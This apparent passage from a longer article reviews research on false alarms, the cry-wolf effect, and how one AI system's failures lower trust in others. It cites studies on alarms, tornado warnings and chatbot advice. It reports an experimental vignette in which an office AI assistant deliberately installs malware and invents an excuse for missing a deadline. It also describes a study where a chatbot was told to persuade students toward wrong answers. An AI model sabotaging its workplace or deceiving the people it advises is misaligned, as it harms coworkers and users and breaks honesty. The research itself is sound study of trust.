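False alarms can do serious damage. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy who lies about a wolf until his neighbours stop coming when he calls, although the false alarms at Y-12 were not lies.

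### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe cases, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the share of true alarms is often this low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

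This happens because the danger is rare. If one case in ten were dangerous, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be true. An AI model that looks for signs of a disease could therefore give mostly false warnings when doctors use it to screen healthy people, and mostly true ones in a specialist clinic.

An alarm that is usually false can still be strong evidence. In the first example, the odds of danger are 1 to 999 before the alarm sounds and about 1 to 10 afterwards, which is 99 times higher. Whether to act on the alarm depends on the stakes. Someone who saves 9 by heeding a true alarm and loses 1 by heeding a false one should stop responding when more than 90% of alarms are false. This detector's alarms are false 91% of the time, so that person should ignore it, though only narrowly. If heeding a true alarm saved 100, the person should respond every time.

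The detector's silence also counts as a statement that all is well. In the example, only one silence in about 99,000 is wrong. A user who judged alarms and silences together would misjudge both, because the alarms are nearly always false and the silences almost never are.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" to mean carrying on with other work while the machine is silent. The second term is confusing, because people who act on an alarm are relying on the machine too. "Trust in silence" is a clearer name, though it refers to what people do, not what they say in surveys.

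Experiments show that people don't fully separate their compliance with an alarm from their trust in its silence. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed dangers would reduce only trust in the alarm's silence.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

In the experiments at the core of *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks to see how false alarms might affect fear and protective behaviour. In one procedure, three successive warnings came before the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. In a later experiment, Breznitz tried to separate the effects on fear from those on behaviour by changing how long people had to decide.

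Outside the laboratory, people can also fear an alarm without acting on it immediately. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. Becker, a resident, said that another alarm would probably still bring a "rush of panic", but that she would wait to find out whether it was real.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding computer task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind this research, reports that the urgency of the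 alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all sound alike. If 25% of alarms are true and the stakes are again 9 and 1, responding to all of them gains an average of 1.5 per alarm, while responding to a random quarter of them gains only 0.375.

Under the threshold rule, the receiver answers every alarm until 90% are false. A receiver who instead matches their response rate to the share of alarms that are true starts ignoring some true alarms as soon as a few alarms are false. If a quarter of alarms are false, a quarter of the true ones get no response. The detector from the first example catches 99 dangers in 100, but a receiver who matches would respond to only 9% of its alarms and so act on only about nine of those dangers.

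That last figure is well beyond the range that Bliss and colleagues tested. Their students were also busy with another task and had little to lose by ignoring an alarm, so people may match their response rate to the alarm's reliability less closely when a mistake could kill someone.

### False alarms compared with missed dangers

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of error in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, while the others had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure.

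One version of the aid was perfect. A second gave many false alarms but never missed a failure, and a third missed most failures but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

| Automated aid | Alarms that were false | Silences that were wrong | Time to respond to a true alarm | Agreement with true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.41 s | 96% |
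| Prone to false alarms | 44% | 0% | 1.69 s | 93% |
| Prone to misses | 0% | 44% | 0.37 s | 100% |

The students with the false-alarm aid still accepted 93% of its true alarms, so they showed little sign of matching. But they took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, probably because they read the gauge first. They were even slower than the unaided students, who took 0.91 seconds to notice comparable failures. As in the tenant's case, people who could check still used most of the true statements, but checking made each one less valuable.

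Even with checking, the students still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they told failures from normal readings less accurately than students with no aid.

Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more closely, which somewhat hurt their joystick work. But they responded to the aid's alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did, reasonably, because those alarms were always true.

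False alarms, by contrast, seemed to reduce trust in the aid's silence too. The second group knew that their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Yet when the aid was silent, their joystick errors were at least 1.8 times as large as those of students with a perfect aid or none. This suggests that they kept looking at the gauge because false statements of one kind had made them doubt true statements of another kind from the same source.

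Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent interruptions may have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may have concluded that the aid was error-prone. Finally, they may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, though the researchers doubt this because the judgements were slower. Still, this group heard an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so glancing at the gauge early was not unreasonable. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, so it is not conclusive, and some other experiments have found that misses also slightly reduce compliance.

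Ignoring alarms affects a person's other work differently from checking them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots monitored traffic alerts while doing a task that resembled flying. As the share of false alerts rose, the students complied with the alerts less and did better at the flying task, perhaps because they had stopped giving the alerts much attention.

### Air traffic controllers

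Experienced professionals may behave differently from students. Air traffic controllers in the United States get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were of no use ("nuisance alerts") at centres that handle aircraft en route, and 44% at those that handle aircraft near airports. For en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91%.

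They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the figures can't show whether nuisance alerts make controllers less responsive. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, instead used radar tracks to work out whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took.

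Of the alerts, 47% were false, and the share varied between facilities. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or react more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close together more often at those facilities.

One likely reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on their screens, and they often acted before the alert sounded. A false alert does little harm to someone who can already see that the two aircraft will pass safely. But the result is therefore weak evidence of how far controllers believe the alerts, since they might have behaved much the same without them. Also, if busier facilities have both more false alerts and more watchful controllers, the two effects could cancel out.

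A chatbot user who already knows the subject is in a similar position to the controllers, who can check an alarm against their screens. The tenant has no such way to check and is closer to the people who hear a tornado siren.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false. The service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, and it calls the share of false warnings the false-alarm ratio. This ratio is the falsehood rate *q* for warnings. The 1% in the first example is a different measure, the share of safe cases in which the detector sounded.

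If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people in places with many false alarms. The economists Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using regional differences in the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) and casualties from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after allowing for their strength and frequency and how much notice people had. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites an increase of 29–40% from the same economists' work.

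However, casualty records don't show what people decided to do. Forecasters may give more false alarms where storms are hard to track, and residents there may also find it harder to see a tornado coming.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms or warnings, finishing each round within about a month. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But once the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were.

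Interviewees also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described it as a forecast event that did not happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described it as a warning given without good reason, and a few of them spoke of forecasters lying. Some people, then, will treat an honest error as deception, even from a public weather service with nothing to gain.

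Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, and matched the answers to five years of county records. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87%. Their guesses were almost unrelated to their own county's figure.

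Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and so were people who thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. People who took shelter during a false alarm may also remember it better than those who didn't.

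Lim and colleagues also asked how a false alarm would affect people's response to the next warning. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Some 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, a delay that could be dangerous when a tornado is minutes away. False alarms mostly brought relief and gratitude, with no clear change in anger.

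The studies differ in several ways that could explain why they disagree:

- **What they measured.** A small change in behaviour can matter a good deal for casualties. If the share of people who take shelter falls from 60% to 55%, the number left exposed rises by an eighth. A survey could easily miss a change of that size.
- **When they asked.** Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado.
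- **How well they knew the local ratio.** The counties in the 2016 surveys had only about 13 warnings each in five years. About 30% of participants lived where every one had been false. With so few warnings, a county's ratio depends a lot on luck, and this tends to hide any real effect. It also makes the link that Trainor and colleagues found, using three years of records, harder to dismiss as noise.
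- **Who answered.** Only 11% of the people whom Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, and women, white people and the elderly were over-represented. Lim and colleagues used a paid online panel from one region.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to different false-alarm rates. LeClerc and Joslyn did this in a laboratory at the University of Washington, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lim and colleagues report that lowering the false-alarm ratio in this work did not significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings.

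People can believe a warning and still ignore it. According to Insurance Journal, residents told to evacuate worry about the expense, the roads and looters. In the 2016 surveys, some people said they had doubted the alert's accuracy, but nearly three times as many said they had not acted because the storm was no threat to them.

On balance, the evidence suggests that false tornado warnings make true ones somewhat less effective, but much less so than matching would imply. If people matched their responses to the warnings' accuracy, they would ignore three-quarters of all warnings, or nearly nine in ten in the south-eastern counties. The harm doesn't seem to depend on people knowing how often warnings are false, since their estimates are far off. They may be responding to a few recent experiences, or to what neighbours and local broadcasters do.

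How much false alarms weaken people's response matters for policy because forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes, unless their methods improve. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters' skill has not changed in recent years, but they now use a higher threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons, whom the article quotes, sees merit in reducing false alarms despite the missed storms and shorter notice. A higher threshold saves lives overall only if people's better response to the remaining warnings saves more lives than the missing warnings would have.

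### One faulty instrument among sound ones

Cockpits and control rooms have many instruments, so a false alarm from one may affect trust in the others. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of trust. When a pilot learns that one instrument is faulty, component-specific trust means doubting only that instrument, while system-wide trust means doubting them all.

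In a related experiment, Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people monitored two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants did not judge the aids independently. Across this line of research, people who had a perfect aid next to an unreliable one tended to treat the pair as a unit, which lowered their trust in the perfect aid.

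People pooled the aids even though they could have told them apart by their separate gauges. In terms of the earlier example with assistants A and B, the aids shared nothing that would make one's mistakes evidence about the other, but people acted as if they did. One explanation is that people steering a drone have little attention left for keeping separate records. That doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because similar results appeared when participants had four aids and no second task.

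Pooling the records of different aids does more harm when people also match how often they respond to how often the alarms are true. Suppose two aids give equal numbers of alarms, and one aid's alarms are always true while the other's are true 70% of the time. Someone who pools and matches will respond to 85% of the alarms from each. That person ignores 15% of the first aid's alarms, all of them true, and responds to more of the second aid's alarms than the 70% its own record would suggest.

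It is less clear how often, in everyday life, a failure in one automated feature makes people doubt others. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails, and who may or may not then doubt the car's other automated features. Lopez says it is unresolved whether people treat such features separately.

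Alarms can be harder to tell apart when they share a sound. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, where controllers use a system with more than 11 kinds of alarm. It warns that controllers who often hear false conflict alerts may come to disregard other alarms with the same sound, such as the one for an aircraft flying too low.

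## Whether one AI's misconduct lowers trust in other AIs

People steering simulated drones trusted a reliable aid less when they also had a faulty one. Someone who uses several AI systems may likewise trust a reliable one less because another is faulty, even if different companies built them. A change in attitude towards one sender caused by what another sender did is called a spillover. In most experiments on spillover between AI systems, participants learn about one system's failure and then say what they expect of others.

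### An algorithm in Arkansas and another in Kentucky

The largest such project is *Algorithmic Transference* by Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. In the first study, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, as in the original news story, and the others read that a person had.

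Participants then rated how likely Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read about an algorithm rated an algorithm working for Kentucky, and the others rated a person doing the same job. The averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (*d* = 0.36). With a gap of that size, a random participant from the algorithm group would rate errors as more likely than a random one from the other group about 60% of the time.

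The result was much the same in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 and 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 and 4.78). Longoni and colleagues call this pattern "algorithmic transference".

Every group in these studies read about a failure, so the gap could partly reflect a belief people already held that algorithms are bad at this job. In a later study, the researchers told everyone that 35–40% of benefit calculations are wrong, and the gap remained, but this figure did not distinguish algorithms' errors from people's. The researchers' tests of why the gap exists provide better evidence.

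### Why people treat algorithms as alike

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is a tendency that psychologists have observed between human groups. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In one study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that calculate benefits at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people who do the same job at 4.46. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure. The gap was as large among participants who scored well on a test of AI knowledge as among those who scored badly.

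The researchers then tried to change the belief that the algorithms were alike. They told some of 403 participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms therefore have very little in common. Among people who had read about a failed algorithm, this lowered the expected failure of the next one from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Both groups had read about the same failure, so the drop of 0.64 shows how much of their pessimism depended on that belief.

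In the example of assistants A and B, this amounts to telling the tenant that *s*, the probability that the two must be of the same kind, is low. The participants' responses matched the formula. The message was heavy-handed, though, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Dai, Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026). In four experiments in different settings, they also found that people generalise more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief most directly explains why people expect the same system to fail again. It explains why they lose trust in other systems only if they also think those systems share the limitation, so the two accounts may describe parts of the same process.

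Whether people should trust one AI less because another failed depends on how the two systems are related. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so one agency's failure is weak evidence about another's system. Chatbot users have more reason to generalize, since products with different names can run on the same underlying model.

### An assistant that sabotages its own office

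These experiments all concern errors, but Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied deliberate misconduct in *The AI Double Standard*. Their participants read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can blame the damage for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and everyone keeps working.

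In the first experiment, 720 participants read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. They rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and all 684 participants answered questions about both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

The table shows average immorality ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, after the neutral story and after the misconduct. The last column is the change for the group divided by the change for the culprit.

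| Culprit | Rating of the culprit | Rating of its group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants: 2.74 → 3.93 | 63% |
| Human assistant | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants: 2.67 → 3.49 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general: 2.51 → 3.61 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general: 4.05 → 4.15 | 3% |

In the first experiment, misconduct spilled over to both groups, with no statistically significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second, one AI's misconduct spilled over to AIs in general, but one person's misconduct did not spill over to humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

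The double standard is in how much the ratings changed. Even after reading about the rogue AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). They may have had little to learn about humans from one story. Anyone who has known hundreds of people already expects a few to behave badly, whereas one story can make up much of what someone knows about how AIs behave. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack the experience to hold stable moral views of AI. If so, spillover should weaken as people get to know more systems.

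Participants also became less inclined to say that AIs deserve moral concern (from 4.28 to 3.65) and very slightly less inclined to expect good behaviour from them (from 4.95 to 4.73).

The story is closer to deception than a wrong benefit calculation is, because the assistant plans a false excuse. But the assistant also harms its coworkers, so the experiment can't separate reactions to the harm from reactions to the dishonesty. Participants also weren't asked whether they would believe what a different AI told them.

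### Failures that a person would not make

The size of a spillover also depends on how much a failure lowers people's opinion of the AI that failed. In the tenant's example, B's expected falsehood rate rises by *s* times the rise in A's, so if people overestimate the rise in A's rate, they will also overestimate the rise in B's.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) shows one way this happens. People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they take a failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and its results were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. Participants who predicted its performance nevertheless expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after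 seeing it fail a hard one.

They then tested real use by showing 905 current or expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is a mistake a person might make, but an answer about brands of baby food is baffling. Other parents had rated the two types of answer as equally useless, yet the baffling ones reduced trust by 75% more. Only 39% of the parents who saw baffling answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Few parents in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively).

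*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid real money to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids only one or two cents more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

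Anthis and colleagues suggest that the effect on trust depends on how clearly people can see where a tool fails. Their tool failed in an obvious pattern, either always on the simplest diagrams or always on the most complex. Dewey's baffling answers had no such pattern, so a parent could not tell which questions were safe to ask.

Participants also rated AI in general before and after, such as whether it makes them more productive. Errors on simple diagrams lowered these ratings slightly more than errors on complex ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant. One tool's mistakes on simple diagrams may therefore have slightly lowered opinions of AI in general, without clearly changing what people would pay for the tool.

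An AI's presentation can also affect these inferences. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people chose between an AI and humans for two kinds of mathematics problem, and the AI was better at only one kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box". A human-like manner may encourage people to generalize too much from an AI's successes as well as its failures.

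### Trust that depends on the system

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that trust in AI is "agent-specific", and that it makes little sense to ask whether people trust AI without specifying which AI and for what. It cites a survey of 48,340 people in which respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. People also trust different systems for different reasons. Their trust in the AI in Google Maps depends mainly on how well it performs, while their trust in autonomous killer drones depends more on whether they think the system is moral.

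The survey is good evidence that people don't treat all AI as one thing, but it doesn't rule out spillover, because it compares levels of trust and spillover is a change in trust. Suppose someone's trust is 90 out of 100 for a navigation app and 50 for a chatbot, and a scandal about the chatbot lowers these figures to 86 and 35. This person still distinguishes the two systems, but the scandal has reduced their trust in both.

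The evidence for agent-specific trust also comes mostly from comparing AI systems with different purposes. Longoni and colleagues, however, compared two algorithms that do the same job. In Manoli and colleagues' experiments, the share carried over was larger when the group was chatbot assistants (63%) than when it was all AIs (39%), although the experiments differed in other ways. People may distinguish between maps, drones and chatbots but still judge chatbots as a group. If so, the systems most similar to the one that lied benefit least from agent-specific trust.

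Research on people who use one AI for several tasks gives mixed results. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students' trust in a general-purpose AI agent depended on the task, and that they withdrew trust most when an action was irreversible and visible to others. By contrast, participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing that they were not.

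*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's estimates of an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. The 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3–4 points higher.

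Much of that link could arise because some people are optimistic about AI throughout. When the researchers used the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task instead of people's estimates of it, 10 points of accuracy raised the next starting estimate by only about 0.9 points. A comparison that removed stable differences between people found no clear carry-over, but it could easily have missed one because each person changed tasks only twice. If experience carries over this weakly between tasks for a single system, it might carry over even less between systems. But a story about an AI ruining someone's life may lower trust in other AIs more than a run of bad grammar suggestions would.

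*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that when a teammate fails, some AI models check that teammate more often, while others check the whole team more often.

### Oversight, brands and disclosure

Telling people that algorithms differ is one way to limit spillover. Longoni and colleagues tested two others, one of which was having a person make the final decision with the algorithm's help. Participants read that Michigan's algorithm had got most of its disability calculations wrong, then rated the chance of error in Ohio. They rated it at 5.39 if Ohio's algorithm would decide alone and 4.30 if a person would make the final decision. The second rating was slightly below the 4.60 that a different group gave a human official after a human failure.

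Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference. But only the second system had a human supervisor, and participants may have thought that a supervised algorithm makes fewer mistakes. They might have given it a lower rating even if they had never heard of the Michigan case.

In the other study, 299 people were told that an algorithm, a person or a brand had made the same miscalculation of benefits, and were then asked about another of the same kind. The rating, where higher meant more spillover, was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Spillover was weaker when the failure was blamed on a brand, but participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's decisions. When a chatbot deceives someone, everyone knows that an AI produced the statement, so naming its developer may protect competitors less than this result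 suggests.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) adapts Akerlof's market for used cars to a pool of good and bad AI systems that people can't tell apart, and lets participants decide whether to delegate tasks to them. Participants adjusted in the right direction as they learned, but not far enough. They used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. The underuse hurts honest developers, who lose more business because of a few bad systems than the average quality of the pool justifies. Partial disclosure about the systems helped, mainly by steering people away from the bad ones.

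This experiment is especially relevant to reliance because it measured what people did. But the bad systems performed poorly rather than deceiving anyone, and participants had to judge the systems together because they looked alike. The results therefore show the harm that judging systems together can do, but are weaker evidence of how readily people do so when they can tell the systems apart.

### From opinions to belief in a statement

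None of these experiments showed people a deceptive statement by one AI and then tested whether they believed a statement by another. The closest measures are expectations of error, moral ratings and decisions about whether to use a system. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) set out to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues, the study found that it does, but this finding also concerns willingness to use a system after poor performance.

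An AI's lie may affect trust in other AIs differently than an error does. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, which includes its sincerity. A wrong benefit calculation mainly damages trust in performance, while a lie damages trust in morality. Distrust might spread less after a lie than after an error if people blame a particular company's motives, or more if they conclude that developers in general train their systems to please at the expense of the truth. No experiment here compares lies and errors with everything else equal.

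The results still allow a rough guess at the size of the effect, if the shares carried over in Manoli and colleagues' experiments are used as *s* in the tenant's example. If the tenant let 39% of the bad news about assistant A count against assistant B, B's expected falsehood rate would rise from 7.6% to 14%, and each answer would be worth about 0.30 instead of 0.62. With a share of 63%, the rate would be 18% and the value 0.10. Both rates are below the tenant's threshold of 20%, so the tenant would keep following B's answers, even though they had lost at least half their value to the tenant. These figures are only illustrative, because ratings of immorality are not probabilities of a false answer.

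A drop in stated trust may also change behaviour less than expected. In three studies, Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for benefits or for help with a consumer complaint. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply to an algorithm than those who had read about an official's failure were to apply to another official. But the first group's higher expectation of failure accounted for only about 25% to 30% of the difference. The rest may be a general dislike of dealing with algorithms, which would exist without any spillover. Everett and colleagues also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to either.

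## Whether people notice that an AI adviser is misleading them

In most spillover experiments, researchers told participants that an AI system had failed. Chatbot users rarely get such an announcement. If an assistant gives a tenant a false deadline and the tenant never finds out, they have no reason to trust that assistant or its competitors less.

### Trust before and after a visible error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people are less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had first watched it make 10 or 15 forecasts, and had seen the right answer after each, were less likely to choose it than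 people who hadn't. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Human forecasters made larger mistakes, but seeing those mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the human forecasters in only one of the four studies that tested this.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people give more weight to advice if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, read the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people.

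The two findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues note, participants in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the algorithm more often than a human. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a later meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two findings. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, which varied with the context and is changing quickly.

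Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answers, which made the algorithm's mistakes obvious. Without those answers, participants might have kept trusting the algorithm.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters when the adviser is a chatbot. Each session went as follows:

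1. The participant answers 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and says how sure they are of each answer.
2. The participant discusses five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each.
3. After each conversation, the participant answers the question again. In some groups, the screen then shows the right answer.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

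In the first three experiments, the participants were students at one American university and the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The table shows how many participants switched in the fifth conversation, depending on how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

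| Question in the fifth conversation | Right answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| The right answer the student was surest of (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| The right answer the student was surest of (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

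In the first two experiments, the adviser's last answer was true for about half of the students. In the third it was false for all of them, so every switch was from a right answer to a wrong one. These students had been 95% sure of their answers on average.

Students who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much the other students relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 students. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, so the contrast between students with and without feedback is unlikely to come from differences between the students themselves.

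Feedback also let people see that an adviser had been honest, and that adviser could then deceive more of them. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up a right answer because a previously reliable adviser argued against it, compared with 38% of those who received none. Sobel's theory of credibility predicts that some advisers will exploit an honest record in this way.

Even with feedback, students did not fully adjust. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen get four questions wrong, when random guessing would have produced about 40%. If a listener knows that an adviser is always wrong on two-option questions, they can get the right answer by choosing the other option. An adviser that is right half the time is useless on such questions, yet 88% of students without feedback switched to its answer.

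### Rejecting a claim without doubting its source

Students without feedback sometimes recognised falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But students who had heard only false answers were no harder to persuade in the fifth conversation than those who had heard only true ones.

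Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The students' caution about judging the adviser was partly reasonable, because when students and other participants were at least 90% sure of an answer to one of these questions, they were still wrong 45% of the time. An adviser's disagreement was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was unreliable.

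People resisted falsehoods better on subjects they already felt sure about. Across all four experiments, the advantage of the AI's true answers over its false ones was only about one percentage point when listeners were 50% confident, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People probably consult chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

People's ratings of the adviser also reflected some of the deception even when their behavior did not. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still switched to its answer. In the second, students without feedback estimated that the adviser that was always wrong said incorrect things somewhat more often than the one that was always right (4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally.

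### Arguments, hints and human advisers

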